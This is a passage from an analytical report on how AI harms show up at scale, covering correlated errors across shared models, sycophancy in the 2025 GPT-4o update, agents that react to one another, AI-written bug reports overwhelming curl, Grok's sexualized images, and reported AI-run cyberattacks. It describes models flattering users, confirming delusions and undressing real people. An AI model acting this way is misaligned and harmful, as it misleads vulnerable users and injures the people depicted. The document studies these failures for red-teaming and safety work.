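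That explanation fits the pattern well, though the study links the pattern to AI mostly through timing. If contestants leave the method to the assistant even though contests reward being different, a programmer who only wants a bug fixed might do the same. The seed is harmless, but if the assistant's usual default were a software component with a security flaw, thousands of companies might acquire the same weakness even though each program passed its own review.

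Forecasting can test whether errors pass from models to people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for correlated forecasters. Some of this correlation must come from the questions, since every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

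Spiro next took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release and checked whether the site's human forecasts had moved toward the models' answers. They had, but movement toward the truth explained the shift, and the remainder was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). This is very weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and forecast much better than any of the three models. Also, the later human forecasts were the first ones recorded after February 1, 2023, only two months after ChatGPT's release, when none of the three models existed yet.

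### What a red team should ask

A red team can start by identifying what else relies on the model, including rival companies' systems, products built on it under other names, and sometimes models trained on its output. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that flaws in a large model can pass to smaller models trained to imitate it. A pharmacy chain can ask its supplier which other chains are customers, but it usually can't see how their systems treat the same people. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to compare decisions across firms.

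The team should also ask whether people the system fails have a real alternative, since another brand's system may fail them too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of 12 models in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The pharmacy's team could put its hardest cases to several rival chatbots, count the cases that all of them get wrong, and make sure customers with such cases can reach a pharmacist.

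A developer can sometimes create alternatives to a single shared model by training several models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this works with a single set of data. If a mistake depends on chance events during training, another training run may avoid it. If the data include nobody from some small group of qualified people, every model may reject that group, and only more data will help. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up one person in 1,000. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600.

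When many firms use the same model, one flaw or attack may affect all of them at once. A swindler who finds a false invoice that deceives one firm's AI payment checker can send it to every firm with the same checker, so the trick can be worth finding even if it takes a lot of work. Shared errors also weaken safeguards within a single company. If two checks each miss 10% of false invoices and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If both checks run on the same model, as many as 10% may get through, the same as with one check.

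Once somebody finds a flaw in a shared model, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can repair it for every customer in a day, whereas separate systems would each need their own repair. An update can spread a new fault just as quickly, so the developer should release it to a small group of customers first.

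## Small effects that accumulate, feed back or overload institutions

AI can also do harm at scale when no single use looks like a failure. A problem that affects one user in a thousand will affect a million people if the system has a billion users. Training a model on its users' approval can make it more flattering with each update. People can use AI to send an office more reasonable letters than its staff can read. A red-teamer who judges one conversation at a time will usually miss these harms, because they only become visible across many conversations.

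### A small share of a very large population

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

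Multiplying each share by the number of users gives the number of people. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. By September 2026 the number had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column assumes the 2025 shares still hold.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 1 billion |
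|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. Because the signs are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the counts substantially. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 0.02% of users, two in seven of the people counted under psychosis or mania would not belong there. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to screening for a rare disease.

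Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. Any group of a billion people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. The same 0.07% could appear whether the chatbot made people ill, had no effect, or helped most of them.

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know what would have happened to similar people without the chatbot. Comparing users with non-users is a poor substitute, because lonely or frightened people may be more likely to start using a chatbot. Following people from before they start would help, but a crisis might have led them to start. Random assignment gives the best comparison. A developer choosing between two acceptable versions of a model can give each to a random group of users and compare the groups later. This would show whether one version is worse than the other, but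 not whether chatbots in general cause psychosis.

Such a comparison would need about 1.2 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% at the usual 5% significance level. Among a billion users, that rise would mean 100,000 more people a week. A large AI company could run this experiment, but an outside researcher almost certainly couldn't. The company should also measure something outside the chat, such as answers to a survey on well-being. Otherwise a warmer model might seem harmful just because more people confided in it.

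A developer can learn something useful before release without settling the question of cause. It can estimate how many vulnerable people will get a bad reply:

people who get a bad reply = users × share in that situation × share of those people who get a bad reply

If 1.5 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning and 2% of them get a dangerous reply, that is 30,000 people a week. The team can take the number of people showing these signs from an existing product and estimate the rate of dangerous replies by testing the new model on realistic conversations. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, although clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The estimate also measures only the quality of the replies, not what happened to the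 people who read them.

### Conversations that could distort a person's judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's replies might affect its users. The researchers, two of them from Anthropic, used AI models to grade 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

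The most common severe form was the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some, the AI treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were conspiring against the user. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues calculate that for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 severe cases of potential reality distortion and 300,000 conversations with severely vulnerable people every day.

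Most of these figures describe what a conversation could do. The researchers also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. The true rates may well be higher, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. But the study had no comparison group, and some of these users might have formed the same beliefs without Claude.

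The grading also adds uncertainty. Over 95% of the AI's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a grader could achieve that rate and still label many moderate cases as severe.

The rate also varies widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. A company that builds a dating coach on the same model should therefore expect a far higher rate than the average over all conversations, and should estimate the rate for its own subject before release.

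In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. People may like such replies at the time and regret them later, or they may want someone else to decide. Either way, a developer that trains its model to earn approval could unintentionally get more of these replies.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

This is probably part of what happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

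During this kind of training, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed.

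The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run the model on prepared questions, and in its A/B test, in which the company gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

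Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because automated tests and A/B results were favorable, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers overruling the testers on the basis of those results the biggest mistake in the episode.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

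In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to let behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even if A/B results were good and the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer some updates to volunteers first, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates. The company has followed up at least partly, adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models in October 2025.

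### Which analysis would have caught it

A larger A/B test would probably not have caught the problem, because the test used much the same measure as the training, and adding users would only have made the result more precise. Suppose that users who hold a mistaken belief approve of 80% of replies that agree with them and 60% of replies that correct them. A model that agrees half the time gets 70% approval, and one that agrees 90% of the time gets 78%. The A/B test would record an eight-point improvement, although many more people would be left with their mistaken belief.

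A direct test for sycophancy would have been much more likely to work. A tester can describe the same quarrel twice, once as each person involved, and ask who was right each time. If the model sides with the speaker both times, it has flattered at least one of them. A few hundred such pairs would be enough to reveal a large change from the previous version. The test is cheap to run, and OpenAI already knew about the risk. Replaying past conversations with the new model could also have helped if the grading instructions covered sycophancy.

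An analyst could have raised the concern even earlier, before any training, by tracing where the new signal came from and what would increase it. Users give a thumbs-up to correct and helpful answers, but also to praise and agreement. The analyst would then ask what other checks would reveal that the model had begun to earn approval through praise and agreement. In April 2025 the only such check was a few testers with no formal power to stop the release.

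Dropping the thumbs-up signal would not have eliminated the risk. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user.

All of this is easier to see afterward, and OpenAI had many other risks to think about. It was also fortunate that the flattery was blatant enough for people to notice within days. A milder shift, repeated over several updates, might have gone unnoticed for much longer unless OpenAI also compared each new model with a fixed older version.

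### Agents that react to one another

Feedback can also arise between AI agents that respond to one another's actions. For example, two pharmacy chains might each use an agent that orders extra stock whenever the wholesaler's supply of a medicine runs low. If one chain places a large order and the supply drops, the other chain's agent buys extra, which lowers the supply further and leads the first agent to buy more. This can create a shortage even though no more patients than usual need the medicine. Agents that run on the same model may be especially prone to this, since they are likely to react in the same way at the same time.

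Whether such a reaction dies out depends on how strongly each action provokes others. If every action leads to g further actions on average, and g is less than 1, one initial action eventually produces this many in total:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If each action by an AI purchasing agent triggers an average of g further actions by other agents, one initial action leads to an average total of two actions when g is 0.5 and ten when g is 0.9, counting the first. When g is 1 or more, the average total grows without limit unless something outside the loop stops it, such as an empty warehouse. A test of one agent alone can't measure g, because it leaves out the others' reactions. Before release, a team can run several agents together in a simulation, place one unusually large order, and check whether the responses shrink or grow from round to round. A daily limit on each agent's orders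 would stop the worst cases even if the simulation missed them.

### When an institution receives more than it can check

Suppose a team receives 40 reports a week and can check 50. An AI writing tool then makes it easier for people to send reports. If the weekly total rises to 45, the team can still check them all. If it rises to 140, the backlog grows by 90 reports every week.

| Extra reports a week | Reports received a week | Backlog after four weeks | Time to clear it if the extra reports then stop |
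|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 0 | None |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 140 | 360 | 36 weeks |

The last column shows why overload can outlast its cause. After the extra reports stop, the team still receives 40 new ones a week, so it can clear only ten from the backlog each week. The backlog from four bad weeks therefore takes more than eight months to clear. Meanwhile, an urgent report waits behind the others unless someone has time to sort them.

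Delays grow before the team reaches its limit because reports don't arrive evenly. In a simple queue model where arrivals and checking times vary at random, the average time from arrival to completion is 1 / (50 − arrivals) weeks. That is half a working day at 40 reports a week, one day at 45, and a full week at 49. The five extra reports that took the team from 40 to 45 did no serious harm, but they used up half of its spare capacity.

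A developer can make a rough version of this calculation before release. It needs to know who will have to read, check or answer what the product helps people send, how much those people can handle, and how much they already receive. If the writing tool has a million users and one in 10,000 sends the team an extra report each week, the team gets 100 more reports a week. It has room for only 10, so the share would have to be no higher than one in 100,000. A developer can't predict such a small share accurately, but it can see that a popular product could overload the team even if very few users send reports.

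The overloaded institution may be a team inside the AI company. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages. If a company wanted a person to review the conversations of all 1.5 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, and each reviewer could handle 200 people a week, it would need 7,500 reviewers. Plans for any safeguard that depends on human review should compare the expected number of cases with the number reviewers can handle.

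### The curl project and AI-written reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and perhaps 30 billion installations altogether. A small group of maintainers looks after it. From April 2019 the project offered a bug bounty, a payment for anyone who reported a real security flaw. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, whose posts include *The pressure*, credits the program with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which it paid more than $100,000.

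In earlier years, more than 15% of the security reports sent to the curl project described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in flaws that AI models had made up. Writing such a report took almost no effort, but disproving it could take a maintainer a long time. In one week that December, the project received twelve reports through the bounty platform HackerOne and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that seven arrived within 16 hours the following month.

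Stenberg first required people to declare whether they had used AI, according to the Linux news site LWN, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned users, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports in the hope of removing the incentive to invent them.

The number of reports fell at first but then rose higher than ever, and the reports were now good. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% identified real vulnerabilities. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. He observed that the backlog would grow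 unless the team handled reports about as fast as they arrived.

Good reports were harder to cope with than bad ones, because the maintainers couldn't dismiss them. They had to fix each real flaw, find out when it had entered the code, and publish a notice. In April Stenberg expected close to 50 confirmed vulnerabilities for the whole year. By November the project had confirmed 81, as he reports in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*.

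In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that they could rest. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, they feared an avalanche of reports when they reopened, but only seven came in the first week, and they had confirmed one of them when he wrote. The pause helped the maintainers, but by October Stenberg was again describing key members of the group as strained to their limits. Ignoring reports is also risky. One that arrived before the October release revealed a serious flaw, the first that curl had rated "high" since 2023. The project brought its release forward by a few weeks to fix it, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

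Since October 26, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public so that volunteers can help assess them. This may spread the work among more people, though it doesn't reduce the total. Stenberg accepts that public reporting also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws.

He has also noticed a feedback loop. Whenever curl announces a set of flaws and fixes, researchers give them to their AI models and look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes, so each batch of repairs leads to more reports. People still start these searches, but the effect on the maintainers' workload is much the same as if AI agents were prompting one another without human involvement.

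In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg recounts that Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email in November. He submitted them to the team over several days to soften the impact. The maintainers judged five to be real vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs, and the other four needed no repair. Many of the reports came with suggested fixes, but people usually still had to work out the repair.

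This was a legitimate use of AI that improved important software, and a red team looking for misuse would have found nothing wrong with it. To anticipate the trouble, the makers of bug-finding tools would have had to ask who would check the results and how many those people could check in a week. They could then have agreed on a pace with the maintainers, sent the most serious findings first, or made each report quicker to check, for instance by shortening it. Halving the checking time would let the team in the example check 100 reports a week instead of 50, which would help a great deal but still not be enough for 140 reports.

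curl's experience might not be typical. In 2025 its bounty program received more reports and more junk than comparable ones, such as those of the open-source projects Ruby and Node, and Stenberg doesn't know exactly why. The flood of good reports seems more general. People from more than two dozen other projects told him that they had seen it too, although he described his poll as quick and unscientific.

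### If no single system is to blame

Developers can object that such effects are too diffuse to attribute to any one system. Stenberg notes that people rarely name the AI tool behind a report. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the models or the people rating them had changed. If nobody can show that a particular model caused a harm, expecting its developer to prevent that harm may seem unfair, and looking for it in advance may seem pointless.

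One reply is that a developer can measure its system's average effect without knowing which people it harmed. Doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer, even though they often can't prove that it caused a particular patient's tumor. Similarly, a randomized comparison of two model versions could show that one leads to more crises, even if no victim can be identified. The GPT-4o episode shows that a company can sometimes trace a change in its model's behavior to one update and reverse it within days, even when the model has hundreds of millions of users. The harm to those users was much harder to measure than the change in behavior.

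The claim that one product makes no difference is true only while the team has spare capacity. Suppose 20 AI tools each send the team five extra reports a week. Five reports alone would do no harm, but together the tools send 100, and the backlog grows by 90 a week. If one developer withdrew its tool, the backlog would grow by 85 instead, which is a small difference but not zero. A developer that looks only at its own five reports won't know whether the team has spare capacity.

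Attribution also matters less for prevention than for blame. A developer doesn't have to prove who caused last year's backlog before it limits how fast its own tool can send reports. Institutions can also protect themselves without attribution, as curl did, although this leaves the work to the people who were overloaded. The objection is much stronger when a court or regulator has to decide which of 20 companies should pay, or when a developer holds back its product and its rivals immediately supply the same thing.

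Harm from an AI system is hardest to measure when it also reaches people who don't use the system. If AI-written bug reports slow down the maintainers of curl, an open-source tool, people who write their reports without AI wait in the same queue. An experiment that compared users with non-users would find equal delays, which might wrongly suggest that AI had no effect. For a service with many local offices, a developer could release its product in some regions first and compare the delays there with those elsewhere. This wouldn't work for curl, which has a single worldwide queue. Its maintainers can compare this year's delays with last year's, but several AI companies released better models in between, and the comparison can't separate one company's contribution from another's.

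## What was anticipated and what happened

People have warned about the misuse of language models since at least 2019, and enough time has passed to compare some of the warnings with what happened. Each comparison has one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Did anyone warn of the harm? | Did it happen? | What investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warning | Yes | Yes | The harm |
| Missed harm | No | Yes | The harm |
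| False alarm | Yes | No, and it wouldn't have happened without the warning either | Nothing |
| Prevented harm | Yes | No, because people acted on the warning | Nothing, or a failed attempt |
| Harm not yet detected | Yes or no | Yes | Nothing so far |

When investigators find no harm after a warning, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong, the harm was prevented, or the harm went undetected. Suppose a red team warns that scammers will use a new chatbot to write fake invoices, the company adds a filter, and a year later no firm has reported a loss. The scammers may never have been interested, the filter may have stopped them, or firms may have paid the invoices without noticing. The company could use the lack of reports to credit its filter, and a critic could use it to dismiss the warning.

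More evidence can sometimes show whether the harm was prevented, was never likely or went unnoticed. A record of blocked requests would suggest that the filter had some effect, although the swindlers may have gone to another chatbot. If a rival released a similar chatbot without a filter and nobody misused it, the warning was probably a false alarm. An audit of a few hundred firms' payments might reveal losses that nobody had noticed. A warning also needs a date, because without one its author can always say that the harm is still to come.

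Interrupted attempts are the best evidence of prevention. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker, found by the company in 2026, who planned to make wide use of an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI. The company says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, since nobody can know how well the plan would have worked.

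### GPT-2 and OpenAI's lessons from 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs in a row, but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model maliciously, in particular to mass-produce disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. GPT-2 was very weak by current standards, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now calls the decision an example of "outsized caution."

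GPT-2 is not known to have caused a flood of disinformation. OpenAI's delayed release might explain this for the nine months the delay lasted, but not afterward, when anyone could download the full model. Either the warning was wrong about this model, or people used it in campaigns that nobody traced.

OpenAI learned more from the next model, GPT-3, because customers used it through OpenAI's own computers. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. OpenAI hadn't anticipated some of these uses and hadn't expected others to be so common. Its examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI's rules and detection systems had at first focused on risks such as misleading political content and malicious code.

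A harm that was on the list but proved far more common than expected doesn't fit neatly into any of the five outcomes. The warning was correct, but a team that relied on it would have put its effort in the wrong place.

OpenAI also misjudged the form that disinformation would take, a mistake that resembles Merton's error of habit. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A pilot study later found that such limits had little effect on how often people broke OpenAI's rules. The company came to think that short posts that make misleading content look popular might be the greater risk.

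The 2022 account is useful because few companies have compared their expectations with their experience so openly. But OpenAI didn't give figures for each kind of misuse and could describe only what it had detected, so outsiders can't check how common the surprises were.

### Sexualized images on X

People had been misusing AI to make sexual images of others for years before Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced them on a huge scale. "Nudify" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. One forum for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 individuals at its peak in 2023, according to a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). In May 2025, the US Congress made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.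 Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on Musk's social network X went well beyond Grok, and that X had blocked his organization's research on it.

Grok has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result publicly. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a British nonprofit, describes the feature as "one-click" editing. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually.

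Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days through January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The Times and the Center each estimated how many were sexualized.

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days, December 31 to January 8 | 11 days, December 29 to January 8 |
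| Images Grok posted | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| How they were sorted | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | AI-assisted analysis |
| Share that counted | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

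The Center found that 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample were sexualized and applied that share to the total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. A random sample of this size should give a share within about 0.7 percentage points of the true one, so sampling error explains almost none of the gap between the two estimates, and the different definitions explain much more. The Center included men and children and counted any image of a person in revealing clothing such as swimwear, while the Times counted only women and made its estimate deliberately conservative.

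A third count roughly agrees with the Times. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, published on January 5, 2026, during the surge, analyzed more than 20,000 of Grok's images. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 43% of all the images therefore showed people in minimal attire who appeared to be women.

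The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from an altered picture adds more error.

These totals don't show how many people were victims, because one person can appear in many images. The Center couldn't tell how many of the people had consented, because it didn't examine the original photographs or the requests, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. The estimates also exclude anything people made privately in Grok's separate app.

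### How a known misuse became a mass one

With an older nudify tool, a user typically had to find the tool, upload a photograph, perhaps pay, save the result and find somewhere to post it. If each of those five steps put off half the people who reached it, only one in 32 would finish. On X, a user could make one request and Grok would post the result publicly. If that single step also put off half the people, 16 times as many would finish.

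These numbers are invented, but X's later actions support the reasoning. On January 8, X restricted image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Publicity mattered too, since the editing feature had been available for two days before Musk's post. Each public result showed other users what they could ask for. A red team testing the feature in private could have learned that Grok would edit a photo to undress a stranger, but not how quickly the practice would spread among users.

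Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, told the Times that earlier tools never had "the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform." By the lower estimate, Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualized images in nine days as the old forum held videos at its peak. The comparison is rough, because a video takes more work to make than a picture.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. In mid-January X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then didn't respond to most requests for images of people in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits didn't cover Grok's app or website, and according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the app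 reportedly still undressed real people in images.

The European Union later amended its AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply, 11 months after the surge.

A red team could easily have predicted the misuse, because people had been using nudify tools for years. The scale of three million images was harder to predict, but xAI didn't need to foresee it to decide that Grok should refuse to undress strangers. X introduced much of the block on such images within about two weeks, so the company could probably have had it ready before the launch.

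This looks more like a failure to act than a failure to foresee, but outsiders don't know what happened inside xAI, which didn't respond to the Times. A better list of harms would have helped if nobody there asked the question. If somebody did ask and the company went ahead anyway, a better list would have made no difference unless the people who wrote it could delay the launch. OpenAI's staff likewise knew about the risk of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

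### Predictions of weaponization

Some of Google's predictions for 2026 were specific enough to check. *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025) describes them as based on trends the company could already see. MSSP Alert quotes two of the predictions, that attackers' use of AI would move "from the exception to the norm" and that they would increasingly use AI agents to automate the steps of an attack.

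The prediction about agents was correct. In September 2026 Google described one criminal who used a team of agents to build and launch a large campaign to steal login details in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. Two months later Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a set of break-ins in which Google's analysts believe an AI system carried out every stage without human involvement (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system studied software makers' fixes to identify the flaws, then attacked computers that still had them. It stole data from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google inferred from comments in the hackers' code that they spoke Russian, but didn't name a group or a government.

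Google's other prediction can't be scored, because "the norm" implies a share of all attacks, and Google hasn't published that share. Mandiant, the Google unit that investigates break-ins, judged that the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 still came from ordinary human and systemic failures. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise fits the prediction, but the count doesn't show which attackers used AI, and investigators may also have become better at noticing attacks.

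Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a wider range of misuse. Suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda offices and individuals with political motives used Claude for cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons development and biological research that could be used to cause harm. Anthropic assesses the AI's contribution to cyberattacks by speed, scale and depth. Depth, the least precise of the three, roughly means how far AI lets someone get with a complex task or inside a victim's systems.

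| | A case from Anthropic's report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Intruders went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours | How long the same people would have taken without AI |
| Scale | One political activist targeted 42 organizations and got inside at least 14 | How many a similar activist could have reached with ordinary tools |
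| Depth | The same activist built a search engine over tens of millions of stolen records, to identify people linked to a political movement | Whether the activist already had the skill to build it more slowly |

Anthropic concludes that, until recently, such campaigns would have required teams of skilled people. This is plausible, but it is the judgment of experienced investigators, not a measurement of how much AI added to the attackers' abilities. Anthropic also warns that more automated attacks are not necessarily more severe. People usually still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

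The two companies' evidence allows a rough score for some common predictions.

| Prediction | What the companies found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will let individuals do the work of skilled teams | Several cases, including the activist | Correct, but nobody knows how common it is |
| AI will run cyberattacks without human direction | A campaign that Google believes was the first | Correct |
| AI will spread disinformation on a mass scale | Mass production, but mostly tiny audiences | Correct about production, largely wrong so far about reach |
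| AI will help people make biological weapons | Research that could serve medicine or weapons, and no known weapon | Unresolved |

The disinformation results help explain why the fear of 2019 was premature. One commercial network in Anthropic's report ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers. The operations with the largest real audiences belonged to state media that already had radio or television channels. AI had made propaganda easy to write, but propagandists still had to find readers. Grok's images, by contrast, appeared on X, which already had an audience. The disinformation operations' reach may also have been small partly because Anthropic closed several of them before they could attract followers.

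Ordinary fraudsters reached victims more easily. A company that ran more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, and these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The company advertised the service as fully human. As with GPT-3, a team that thought only about propaganda and weapons would have missed a large share of the harm.

The biological cases are the hardest to judge. Anthropic describes five, all involving working scientists, and doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm or that the cases show an imminent threat. In one, its filters confined a researcher to older, weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help, so the filters seem to have worked as prevention. But in another, a service resold access to Claude and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A block at one company may therefore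 only move the work elsewhere.

Work on conventional weapons had gone further. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and it has no evidence that the group built a weapon ready for use.

### Hypothetical harms and unseen ones

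Some terrorism scholars think that predictions about terrorists' use of AI have gone beyond the evidence. They accept that AI speeds up propaganda, translation and research on targets, but see little sign that it has made terrorists much better at carrying out attacks. In their view, automated recruitment and new kinds of weapon remain largely hypothetical, because terrorists tend to choose cheap, reliable tools such as knives and vehicles. They also note that politicians were warning of devastating cyberattacks by terrorists in 2009, and that nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist group. Governments that prepare for imagined attacks have less money and attention for likelier ones.

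The usual reply is that AI companies see only the misuse they detect on their own platforms. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't track an influence operation once the material leaves Claude. Some attackers it caught had used access keys stolen from its customers, so their requests looked like the customers' own. No company can monitor how people use models they download and run on their own computers. Outsiders can also learn of misuse very late. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that the group had begun using AI years earlier.

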